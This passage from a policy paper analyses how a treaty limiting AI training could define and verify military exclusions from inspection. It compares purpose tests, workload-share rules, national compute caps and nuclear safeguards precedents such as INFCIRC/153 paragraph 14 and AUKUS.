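European procurement law has a test that depends less on what the owner says it intends. EU governments must normally open large purchases to competition from companies in other member states. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a state depart from these rules where it considers this necessary to protect essential security interests connected with arms, munitions and war material. However, such measures must not distort competition in products "not intended for specifically military purposes" (quoted in Grahnlaw, 2009, a blog on EU law).

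The state thus has wide discretion over what its security requires, but less over which products qualify. According to Heuninckx (2014), a product must in principle appear on a list that the Council drew up in 1958. The Council can amend the list only by unanimous vote and had not done so in the 56 years before he wrote. A fixed list of military hardware in an AI treaty would probably go out of date much sooner.

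In *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (2012, C-615/10), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how the limit applies to equipment that civilians could also use. The Finnish armed forces had bought a tiltable turntable for electromagnetic measurements without the usual open competition. They wanted it for military purposes, but it had very similar civilian applications. The Court held that a state could avoid the competition only if the turntable's own characteristics showed that it had been specially designed and developed for military purposes, which could include substantially modifying an existing product. The buyer's intention was not enough. The Court left the Finnish judges to decide whether the turntable met this standard.

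Having a military customer is also not enough to show a military purpose. In an earlier judgment on helicopters, the CJEU (2008) held that a government must follow the normal rules when it buys equipment whose military use is "hardly certain", and also when it supplies helicopters to military corps for civilian use. Under this reasoning, a data center would not qualify for an exclusion just because its owner had a defense contract for ordinary office software.

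This test works poorly for computing hardware, however. A turntable's design may limit what anyone can do with it, but a general-purpose AI chip can train either a weapons model or a shopping assistant. El Capitan, the nuclear weapons supercomputer, runs on AMD processors that commercial customers can also buy. If a treaty body looked only at the chips, El Capitan could fail the test even though it is one of the clearest candidates for exclusion.

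The body could instead examine the building for signs of special design, such as shielding against electronic eavesdropping, a connection to a classified network and reinforced walls. These features are expensive, so faking a military purpose this way would cost more than adding a sentence to a contract. But they are evidence only that a building can protect secrets, not that it holds any. The owner could use the same building for a commercial training run and spread the extra cost over many years of training.

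Much would depend on who applied the test. European Commission guidance on Article 346 calls for a case-by-case assessment, proportionality and a strict interpretation, but national courts may give governments more latitude. *Belgian State Council confirms wide discretion under Article 346 TFEU*, a note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes a challenge to a Belgian defense contract for a 20-year partnership covering several activities. The challenger objected that the government had exempted the entire contract from competition when it could have divided it into lots and opened some of them. The court accepted that the government had wide discretion. A state with a data center used for both military and civilian work could similarly ask to exclude the whole site, and a treaty could prevent this by requiring the state to separate the two where it reasonably can.

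### Direct state authority

The remaining version of the test depends on who directs the AI development. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify whether each country's regulation of AI meets common standards. Other countries could ban imports of goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains. The proposal leaves military AI for later, on the grounds that arms control is slow and that companies were doing most of the advanced work. According to the figures it cites, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the American government about $3 billion.

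Trager and colleagues count AI as civilian unless it is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as armed forces and intelligence agencies. An excluded project must therefore have both direct state authority and a sensitive purpose. A product that a defense contractor develops on its own initiative fails the first condition, and a forecasting model that a government weather service trains fails the second.

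The same paper also says that the distinction between civilian and military AI rests on the technology's "application context". This criterion can conflict with the definition. When an army buys a finished commercial model, the model is civilian by the definition, because a company built it, but the army's use of it is military. The definition is more useful for a treaty on training, because inspectors want to know who is building a model before anyone has used it.

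Authority is also easier to establish than purpose, because ownership, budgets and the power to appoint managers are evidence of it. The example site would remain open at both 5% and 60%, because a company owns and runs it and the ministry is only a customer. A company acting alone could not fake eligibility without giving up control of its own project, which few would willingly do.

A company could meet a "direct authority" test more easily if its government were willing to help. Governments often use private contractors to run their most sensitive facilities, including Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory that houses the El Capitan supercomputer. "Direct authority" would have to cover such arrangements, and a government could then sign a similar agreement with an AI developer and put an official in charge on paper, without supervising the engineers' work.

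The definition might also exclude far more in the future than it would have in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states will be involved in the major AI projects that a treaty would have to monitor. If governments took over the leading developers, all of those projects would satisfy the authority condition. Whether they remained open to inspection would then depend only on whether they served "sensitive purposes", and the parties would again have to argue about purpose.

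### The example site under each test

The table applies each test to the whole site and assumes that a private company built and runs it with standard commercial hardware.

| Test | 5% defense work | 60% defense work |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive purpose | Open | Open |
| Primary purpose | Open, unless revenue counts and the ministry pays an extreme price | Possibly closed, depending on the measure |
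| Special design | Open | Open, unless the owner rebuilds it for military use |
| Direct state authority | Open | Open, unless the state takes control |

All four tests would guard better than the American nuclear rules against the small contract, which could close the entire site if the state had discretion. But they would also give an honest ministry less protection. At 60%, the ministry has 60,000 chips on secret work, and under three of the tests inspectors could normally still enter the site that holds them.

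Applying the tests to clusters would help, because the ministry's own cluster does only defense work. It would satisfy both "exclusively" and "primarily", and the commercial chips next door would stay open. The cluster might still fail the special design test because its chips are standard, or the state authority test if the ministry is running a model that it bought. However, the closed area would grow with the contract. At 60%, the closed cluster could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 12 times as much as at 5%. A purpose test does not limit that figure as long as the work is military.

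### Commercial data centers on military land

Some governments are making the boundary harder to draw by inviting AI companies onto military bases. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Defense Department to identify suitable sites on its installations and lease land competitively for data center projects. In October the Air Force asked companies to propose AI data centers on about 3,100 acres at five bases, including Edwards in California, where it tests aircraft, and Robins in Georgia. The bases offer companies land and a possible way to get power, which they have struggled to find elsewhere.

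A commercial tenant's data center does not gain a military purpose because the landlord is an air force. It would fail the exclusive and primary tests if it served the public, and a lease alone gives the state no authority over the models inside. Under the American nuclear rules, however, land that the Defense Department owns can count as the department's own location, so the department could close the site to inspectors regardless of what the tenant was doing there.

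Rent could blur the distinction further. American law lets the armed forces accept rent in kind as well as in cash. If a tenant paid part of its rent in computing time, the site would have a genuine defense workload from its first day, and the company could ask for an exclusion without seeking a separate defense contract. An exclusive-purpose test would still reject the request for the whole site, but a vague primary-purpose test would let the parties argue about it.

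Access is a separate problem because inspectors on their way to a commercial building at Edwards might see aircraft, antennas or the routine of the base. The Air Force would then have a legitimate reason to delay them, and a few weeks could be enough for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists as an option a ban on placing AI data centers alongside sensitive military facilities, on the grounds that inspections, and tracking of computing in general, carry a greater risk of leaking secrets when the data center is part of a base. It rates the ban as highly feasible within one or two years.

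The paper offers this as one mechanism among many and does not draft a treaty rule. Such a rule would have to define "sensitive" and specify what happens to data centers that companies had already built. It would also be hard to apply to an army's own AI clusters, which naturally belong on bases. A ban that covered only commercial operators would avoid this problem and still keep commercial and military sites apart. For existing sites, a treaty could instead require a separate fence and entrance, so that inspectors never crossed the rest of the base.

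The same paper also lists a ban on mixing AI and other computing in one data center. Inspectors learn less from a building's total power use if it also houses non-AI workloads that use a lot of power. Combined with the rule on bases, the ban would keep commercial AI in its own buildings, which an exclusive-purpose test also encourages.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. They are discussing where to put the buildings, and their own draft has no military exclusion. In a treaty with such an exclusion, classifying data centers this way could make every large AI data center eligible, so the text would need to state that military status gives no right to refuse inspectors.

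### When one model serves both customers

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for work on military uses of AI. All four also sell general-purpose models to the public. A defense ministry and a bank can use copies of the same model, and the training run that produced it served both. This is a harder problem for a purpose test than a site with both kinds of customer, because a single training run can't be physically divided between them.

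The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A developer could hardly claim that such a model has an exclusively military purpose unless it promised never to sell the model to non-military customers. Under a looser test, the developer could cite its defense contract and argue, perhaps sincerely, that national security was the main reason for the training run.

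But an honest state does not need to close the whole training site. It can train the general model at an inspected site, then send a copy to a closed cluster for further training on secret data. If that extra training takes 1% of the computation of the example site's 90-day run, it needs about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which the ministry's 5,000 chips could do in about 18 days. The EU Court's reference to substantial modification in InsTiimi supports this division, because it would let the adapted version count as military without changing the status of the original. The arrangement would disadvantage a state that wants to use secret data throughout the main run, and its rivals would learn roughly how large its military's underlying model is.

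For training runs at a closed site, the treaty could end the exclusion when the model is put to civilian use, much as Recital 24 of the AI Act applies the ordinary rules to military systems later used for civilian purposes. A treaty could forbid a state or company to sell a model from an excluded site, or to build a commercial product on it, until inspectors had examined its training records and counted the run against the relevant limits. The treaty text should name models as well as systems. The AI Act's military exclusion refers only to systems, while its exclusion for scientific research mentions both.

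Such a rule would reduce the gain from cheating. In the earlier calculation, the gain from uninspected training was 100, the cost of appearing eligible was 20 and a weak penalty was 50, so cheating was worthwhile even when detection was certain. Suppose 70 of that gain comes from selling the model. If the rule reliably prevents the sale, the gain falls to 30, and a detection probability above (30 − 20) / 50, or 0.2, would deter cheating. If the rule has only a 50% chance of preventing the sale, the expected gain is 65 and the detection probability must exceed 0.9.

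The test then depends on tracing a product back to the site where its developer trained it. A treaty could help by requiring companies to show which inspected chips they used to train each large model they release. A model with no such record would attract attention. But a developer could use a secret model to write training data for a smaller one, then present accurate and complete records for the smaller model. It could also keep the secret model for its own research and never sell it.

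The rule also takes effect late. That works for the AI Act, which largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. But a treaty that capped training because the resulting model might itself be dangerous would gain little from a check on sales, since the model would already exist by then. For such a treaty, following the model would mainly help by removing the commercial motive, and the parties would still need to limit how much training the closed sites could do.

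## Limits on compute and on share of workload

Negotiators who distrust purpose tests may prefer rules based on numbers, because counting chips is easier than establishing what a ministry intends to do with them. Two inspectors who count the chips in the same room should get the same answer, and neither has to read a secret contract.

A workload share test, which sets a minimum military percentage, requires someone to decide which work is military. A compute allowance avoids that decision because it caps a state's closed chips regardless of what they are used for.

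### What a share test leaves hidden

Suppose the treaty sets the minimum at 50% and the defense ministry uses exactly half of the example site's 100,000 chips. The state can then close the whole site to inspectors. In 90 days, the other 50,000 chips could perform about 1.55 × 10^26 FLOP of uninspected commercial training, which is more than California's threshold.

The amount of commercial training a site can hide also grows with the site's size. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio is due to have about a million AI chips when complete, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. The table shows how much a site could hide in 90 days while just meeting the minimum.

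| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Hidden at a 50% minimum | Hidden at a 90% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

At a 90% minimum, the largest site could hide as much commercial training as the whole example site can perform. Keeping the hidden training below 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would require a minimum of about 97% at the example site and 99.7% at a site ten times as large. A rule that strict is almost an exclusive-purpose test.

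If the minimum share is s, a company that wants to hide C commercial chips needs at least this many military chips beside them:

C × s / (1 − s)

If the minimum military share is 50%, hiding one commercial chip takes one military chip. If it is 90%, it takes nine. This would be expensive for a company acting alone, but a government with a lot of real military computing already has the work it needs and only has to move it into the company's building. With 60,000 military chips, it could hide another 60,000 commercial ones at a 50% minimum. Even at 90%, it could hide about 6,700, enough for 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The states with the largest military programs could therefore hide the most commercial training.

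The workload-share test prevents a small contract from exempting a large site, but limiting the exclusion to the ministry's own cluster does the same without requiring a percentage.

The share test is also awkward to verify. Inspectors could avoid examining the secret work by measuring the commercial work and assuming that the rest is military, but if they can already inspect the commercial part of the site, the state has no need to close that part to them. The test is mainly useful where the two workloads can't be separated, for instance because jobs of both kinds move between the same chips from hour to hour.

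### Padding the military share

A company near the minimum has a reason to add military work, or something that counts as military work, until it qualifies. How easily it can do this depends on what the treaty counts.

Chips are the simplest unit to count, but a company could give the ministry 50,000 old chips, each a tenth as fast as an H100, and keep 50,000 H100s for itself. Half of the chips would then be military, even though the company controlled 91% of the computing capacity. Counting in H100-equivalents would prevent this, but it would still credit the ministry with chips that it reserved and never used.

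Chip-hours measure actual use, but the ministry could inflate them by running low-priority jobs, such as another search through old satellite images, on otherwise idle chips. No outsider could prove that the jobs were pointless. This padding would occupy half the site, or 50,000 chips, which cost $1.55 billion at the earlier price of $31,000 each. If the chips last four years, using them for 90 days costs about $96 million, before electricity. A developer that expected billions from the hidden model might accept that cost, especially if the ministry was paying.

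FLOP can understate an honest site's weapons work, even though they seem like the natural unit for a treaty on training. Warhead simulations usually need high-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about a fifteenth of its peak speed for AI work. If a weapons laboratory used half of its chips for simulations and half for AI training, and both ran equally close to their peaks, the simulations would account for only about 6% of the FLOP. A cheat could use simple, repetitive calculations to overstate the share of its work that isn't training. These might run at 80% of a chip's peak, compared with 40% for real training, so a third of the site's chips could produce half of its FLOP.

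Revenue is as easy to manipulate here as under a primary-purpose test. The next table compares the units at a site that just passes a 50% test.

| Unit | Form of padding | Share of real capacity left for commercial training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Old chips for the ministry, new ones for the company | 91% |
| Chip-hours | Low-priority defense jobs | 50% |
| FLOP | Repetitive calculations at 80% of peak | 67% |
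| Revenue | Ministry pays about 19 times the commercial rate | 95% |

Chip-hours, weighted by the speed of each chip, are the best measure of workload share, but they still produce the wrong result if the treaty averages them over too long a period. A company could use the entire example site for 90 days and leave it to the ministry for the rest of the year. The site's annual military share would be 75%, even though all 100,000 chips had spent three months on one commercial model.

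Monthly averages would expose the run, but they would also penalize a ministry whose needs vary. An intelligence agency might use most of a site during a crisis and very little six months later. If the site lost its exclusion in every quiet month, the agency would have to admit inspectors or invent work to keep them out. Monthly figures would also reveal to a rival when the agency was unusually busy.

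A model with both military and commercial customers is harder to count. Suppose a site spends 60% of its chip-hours on a general-purpose model that both the ministry and the public will use, 20% on purely military work and 20% on purely commercial work. The military share is 80% if the shared model counts as military, 50% if the parties split it evenly, and 20% if it counts as commercial. Under the first rule, a developer could raise its military share from 20% to 80% by selling the ministry a license.

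The safest rule would count a training run as commercial if the developer may sell the model, or anything derived from it, to non-military customers. A token military license would then not qualify the run for the exclusion. But a ministry that shares the cost of a general-purpose model would get no credit for doing so, and the rule relies on the developer's promise about future sales.

### A fixed ceiling on closed computing

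An allowance starts from the amount of training that the treaty wants to prevent. One H100-equivalent at 40% utilization performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If L is the training limit in FLOP, the number of chips that could reach it in one year is:

N = L / (1.26 × 10^22)

Published proposals differ widely on L. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, four of the eight proposals would prohibit training above a set level. Scher and colleagues choose 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues choose 10^25, and Aguirre chooses 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues. California's figure of 10^26 falls between the last two levels. The final column of the table shows how long a site with 5,000 chips would take to reach each level.

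| Training limit | Chips that reach it in a year | Time for 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | 6 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 790 | 58 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 7,900 | 19 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 79,000 | 16 years |

A site with 5,000 chips used only for military work would pass any share test, yet it could perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than six times the EU threshold. An allowance of 790 chips would force the state to open most of that site, even if its purpose were genuinely military. Supporters of a compute limit would see this as a strength. They would argue that if the treaty exists because large models are dangerous, a large model that an army trains in secret is at least as worrying as one that a company trains.

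The numbers in the table are ceilings that a cautious negotiator would reduce. About 630 chips at 50% utilization would reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and about 400 chips at 40% utilization would reach it in two years. An allowance limits how fast closed chips can work, but without inspectors nobody can verify how long a run has lasted.

Training at a closed site can also start from an existing model. Suppose a developer trains a model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at an inspected site and gives the ministry a copy. With 790 chips, the ministry could continue the training and take the total past 10^25 FLOP in about 37 days. A treaty could reduce this risk by basing the allowance on a lower limit for further training. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets such a limit at 10^23 FLOP, but eight chips could reach that in a year. The same draft leaves 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which could perform twice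 as much computation in that time, so no practical allowance would enforce a limit that low.

For limits on full training runs, the allowance has an advantage over the share test because every closed chip that a government lends to a company is one that its own agencies cannot use in secret. In the earlier calculation with a weak penalty, cheating was worthwhile even if detection was certain. If the government also has to give up secret work worth 70, what it gives up to appear eligible rises from 20 to 90, and a detection probability above 0.2 is enough to deter it. Under a share test, by contrast, more military work creates room for more commercial work.

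A compute limit discourages a state from sharing its exclusion with companies only if the allowance is scarce. A state with an allowance of 7,900 chips and real secret work for 2,000 could offer the other 5,900 to a favored company without taking any from its own agencies. The treaty would forbid this only if it added a purpose test. The company would gain privacy, but it could not train a model past 10^26 FLOP within a year on those chips.

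### Why the ceiling has to be national

A limit on each site would be easy to evade. Ten closed sites with 790 chips each would all comply with a per-site limit designed for 10^25 FLOP. If their owner linked them, they would have as much capacity as one site with 7,900 chips and could approach 10^26 FLOP in a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this kind of evasion compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below the amount banks must report.

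The scheme depends on whether chips in different places can train one model efficiently. Training normally requires chips to exchange updates at every step, so developers have preferred to keep them in one building with very fast connections. That preference is weakening as single sites run short of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings and that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Meta has trained its own models on the first stage of Prometheus, which also spans several buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks for training across sites, although delays over long distances remain a problem.

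Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in computing, estimated how much longer and more expensive training would be across much greater distances. Its example links 23 American sites, with 10 gigawatts of power in total, through a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then combine their updates before starting the next batch. Processing a batch takes about five seconds, and combining the updates takes roughly 220 milliseconds. The run would therefore last at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. These figures are calculations rather than the results of a trial. Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing single large sites where they can get enough power.

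Such a network would carry about 6 million gigabits of data per second between neighboring sites. Inspectors could look for connections on that scale without entering a closed building. However, newer training methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results.

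*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers have since extended the method. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and it matched the quality of a model trained in one data center. A large office building might have a connection that fast, so a treaty could not rely on a search for unusual cables.

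Groups of volunteers have gone further with ordinary internet connections. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that the Templar project trained in March 2026 with more than 70 contributors and no central cluster. It came close to Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard benchmarks, but that model was almost three years old by then. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

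That gap should give a treaty body little reassurance. Epoch AI attributes it mainly to the difficulty of assembling enough chips, and a government with ten closed sites would already have them. The government would also have better network connections than the volunteers and no need to coordinate strangers. Splitting the training across sites would still lose some efficiency. In the DiLoCo results that Epoch AI cites, going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5. With a loss of that size, ten sites of 790 chips each would do the useful work of about 5,300 chips in one place, far more than the 790 that a per-site limit was supposed to allow.

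The same reasoning applies to larger sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s and uses 20 data centers with 5,000 each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, addresses this problem by defining thousands of chips under one owner's control as a single large cluster, even when the chips are in many locations.

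A national allowance would need to count a state's closed chips abroad, including those on military bases and those it rents from foreign companies. Ten allied governments with 790 chips each could still pool them, just as one government could. The treaty could require each closed site to work only for the state that claims it, but a ban on sending partly trained models between allies would be hard to enforce. Negotiators might have to give an alliance a joint allowance, or set each member's allowance low enough that pooling did little harm.

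Small allowances are also hard to police from outside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A state that reported one closed room of 790 chips could have nine more such rooms, so enforcing the allowance depends on an accurate count of the state's chips.

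### Caps in the test ban and chemical weapons treaties

Arms control treaties already contain numerical limits on sensitive activities. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers for evidence of a nuclear explosion. The inspected state could declare restricted-access sites within that area, each covering at most 4 square kilometers and all of them together at most 50 (CTBTO, 2023). These sites could therefore take up no more than 5% of the largest possible inspection area.

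The test ban's limit of 4 square kilometers per site prevents one large closed zone, and its total limit of 50 square kilometers stops the state from covering the area with small ones. Sites must also be at least 20 meters apart, so that a state cannot join several together. An AI treaty could copy the combination of a site limit and a total limit, but requiring a gap between sites would achieve little, since cables can link sites 20 kilometers apart as easily as sites 20 meters apart. The total limit would also have to apply to the whole country, whereas the test ban's total applies to a single inspection.

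Restricted sites are also partly open to inspectors, so the arrangement is closer to managed access with a guaranteed minimum than to an exclusion. Inspectors may place equipment up to the boundary and look at any open ground inside it. If they show that they need to enter, the state must admit some of them for specific tasks, though it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate the terms. The state makes the final decision about access.

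The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a closer parallel to a national allowance. It lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, listed in its Schedule 1, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each state to holding one tonne in total at any time and acquiring one tonne in any year. Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 liters and the combined volume of vessels larger than 5 liters may not exceed 500 liters.

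The convention thus limits the stock, the number of main production sites and the capacity of the equipment, with exceptions for smaller quantities. A second facility can make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and other approved facilities can each make the same amount for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes don't have to report it. States may transfer the chemicals only to other parties, and the recipient can't pass them on. A similar rule for AI could stop one ally from lending its closed chips to another.

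Limiting each country to one excluded AI site would make a national total easier to check and remove the problem of linked sites. But it would also give an enemy one obvious target and force agencies that keep secrets from each other to share a building. Two or three sites under a combined limit might be more realistic.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states will accept a low national ceiling on a dangerous military technology, but it does not show that they can verify one while keeping inspectors out. This limits its value as a precedent for supporters of closed sites. The small-scale facility is open to visiting inspectors and monitored by instruments that stay on site, partly to confirm that the state has not exceeded one tonne. The convention also limits the chemicals to quantities that the permitted purposes can justify, so it combines a purpose test with a cap.

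### When military demand exceeds the allowance

The main objection to an allowance is that armies and intelligence agencies may need far more computing than a safe ceiling would permit. The major military powers do not publish totals for their AI chips, but one US supercomputer, El Capitan, gives some idea of the scale. It has about 44,500 AMD processors, each with a peak speed for AI work close to that of an H100. That is more than five times an allowance of 7,900 chips and more than 50 times an allowance of 790. At 40% utilization, the machine could perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

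Ownership records do not show how much more compute governments use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments may own some of the rest, and they also rent chips recorded under a cloud company's name. Future demand could be much larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers an American national project with 7.4 gigawatts of power, enough for about 7.4 million H100-equivalents at the ratio used earlier. However, that hypothetical project would aim to speed up AI development, and a treaty that capped training would be meant partly to prevent such projects.

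Some secret work needs fewer chips than these figures suggest. An agency might use a model with 100 billion parameters to read a billion intercepted messages a day, each 500 tokens long. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the daily total is 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilization, about 2,900 chips could handle this. The agency would fit within an allowance of 7,900 chips but not one of 790. Analyzing video, or writing long chains of reasoning about each message, could require many times more chips.

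Negotiators could raise the allowance, but each extra chip would add to what a party that cheats could train in secret. It may be better to keep the fully closed allowance small, reserve it for the most sensitive work, and let larger military sites operate under partial monitoring. Inspectors at those sites would check only whether a big training run was taking place, and the content of the work would remain secret.

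One option is to limit the connections between chips. A message-reading system can divide its work among many small groups of chips that rarely communicate, while conventional training needs fast links between all the chips. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include such restrictions. Inspectors could check and seal the cabling before the agency loaded any secret data. But methods such as DiLoCo are making it easier to train over slow connections, so this safeguard will probably weaken.

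Another option is to measure the site's activity from outside. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would record a data center's power use, so that a trusted computer could check whether the operator's declared work accounts for all the computing done there. Wasil and colleagues caution that energy readings may reveal only large violations. On a machine the size of El Capitan, an error of 5% corresponds to about 2,200 chips, which could perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. An error of that size would be tolerable under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it would make the measurement useless for checking a limit of 10^25.

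Baker and colleagues also warn that the technical methods can probably be circumvented until researchers improve them substantially. In the meantime, they suggest interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, neither of which needs new equipment. A weapons laboratory would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors question its staff, so for the first few years a state with a machine like El Capitan would probably demand either a much larger allowance or a separate exemption for that machine.

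## Declaration, expiry and review as conditions of exclusion

To enforce a national allowance, other states need a count of the chips that each government has closed to inspectors. A treaty could require this count as a condition of the exclusion. A state could close a site if it reported the site's existence and computing capacity and gave up the exclusion after a set time. The treaty body would not need to decide whether the work was military, so the state would not need to describe it.

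A company that falsely relabels a training site as military could still report its location and chip count truthfully. Declaration and expiry therefore do little to prevent relabeling when a site is first excluded from inspection. Their value depends on what other states can work out from the declared figures and what inspectors can check once the exclusion ends.

### The nuclear clause on military use

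The closest model is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The paragraph covers nuclear material that a state wants to use for a military activity the NPT does not forbid, such as powering a submarine. Normal safeguards stop for that material under certain conditions, which would apply to chips roughly as follows.

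| Condition in paragraph 14 | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|
| The state informs the agency of the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes | The state reports that it is moving chips to a closed site and confirms that it did not acquire them on a promise of civilian use |
| It promises not to use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosives during the exclusion | It promises that the chips will do no commercial training and no training above the treaty's limit |
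| Safeguards stop only while the material is in the military activity | Inspectors lose access only while the chips do the declared kind of work |
| The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports | The state reports the number and type of closed chips, and any that it sends abroad |
| Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use | Inspectors regain access as soon as the chips serve a commercial customer |
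| The agency agrees to the timing, procedures and reporting, without approving the military activity or receiving classified knowledge of it | The treaty body agrees to dates, counts and reports, without judging the military work |

Paragraph 14 exempts material rather than buildings, so at the example site it would cover only the ministry's 5,000 chips. Outsiders also learn the total amount exempted under the clause, which they cannot learn under the American exclusion because it is undeclared.

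The agency does not approve the military activity, so a treaty body with the same powers could not reject a site merely because it doubted the label. But it would hold the state's written promise not to do any commercial training there. If a model from the closed chips later appeared in a commercial product, other states would therefore not have to argue about the site's primary purpose.

Paragraph 14 is loosely worded in places. An arrangement must identify the period or circumstances of the exclusion only "to the extent possible", so it may have no end date. The term "non-proscribed military activity" has no formal definition, as the IAEA's secretariat acknowledged in a 1987 letter. The IAEA's *Communication dated 1 June 2023 received from the Permanent Mission* (2023) quotes the letter and contains China's summary of a workshop it hosted, along with the speakers' slides. According to the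 letter, most of the drafters wanted a narrow reading, under which enriching uranium for a submarine would remain under safeguards but running the submarine's reactor would not.

An AI treaty could similarly distinguish between training a general-purpose model at an inspected site and adapting or running it on closed chips.

Uranium is easier to check than chips after an exclusion ends, and treaty wording cannot change that. If somebody removes fuel from a reactor, inspectors can find that some is missing when the material returns to safeguards. A chip looks the same whether it has spent 90 days training a commercial model or searching satellite images, and counting the chips does not reveal the difference.

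### Australia's submarines

AUKUS is the first major test of Paragraph 14. Under this 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia replace six diesel-electric submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. The reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium, two tonnes or more of it according to China's 2023 workshop summary.

Australia began formal technical consultations with the IAEA in May 2023. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) reports that they were still under way in June 2026, although inspectors had already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* notes that no country had concluded an arrangement under the clause by November. The exclusion has existed for more than 50 years, but there is still no experience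 of how it works in practice.

*Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2025) argues that the clause is not a loophole, because the drafters of the NPT foresaw nuclear submarines. The three countries' agreement forbids any transfer of fuel until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA. The fuel will arrive in complete, welded power units that never need refueling. Removing the uranium would be slow and visible and would disable the submarine. Turning the uranium into a weapon would also require chemical plants that Australia does not have and has promised not to build.

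Darwish (2024), in *Charting the Course*, adds that the exclusion would apply only while the fuel is in use in a submarine. Storage, transport and disposal would remain under safeguards, so normal accounting would reveal any unauthorized removal. Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official who spoke at two of China's workshops, is much less confident. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, he warns of a "safeguards gap" in which the agency loses continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where the material has been.

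Much of the partners' case depends on physical barriers that chips lack. A closed chip needs no further processing before it can do forbidden training, and an operator can switch it to another job in minutes without disabling anything. Rauf's worry about lost knowledge is therefore more serious for a data center than for a submarine. The rule against early transfer would work well for chips, which could stay under inspection until the state and the treaty body agreed on an arrangement, so that a slow negotiation would not give the state an exclusion without agreed terms. The rule would be harder to apply to military chips already in secret buildings when the treaty began.

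China objects mainly to how the partners and the IAEA are making the decision. A later workshop summary, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025), argues that all member states should take part because the first arrangement will affect their rights. It also records a dispute about the agency's glossary. An older edition said that such an arrangement would go to the Board of Governors for "prior approval", while the 2022 edition says only that the agency will report it to the Board.

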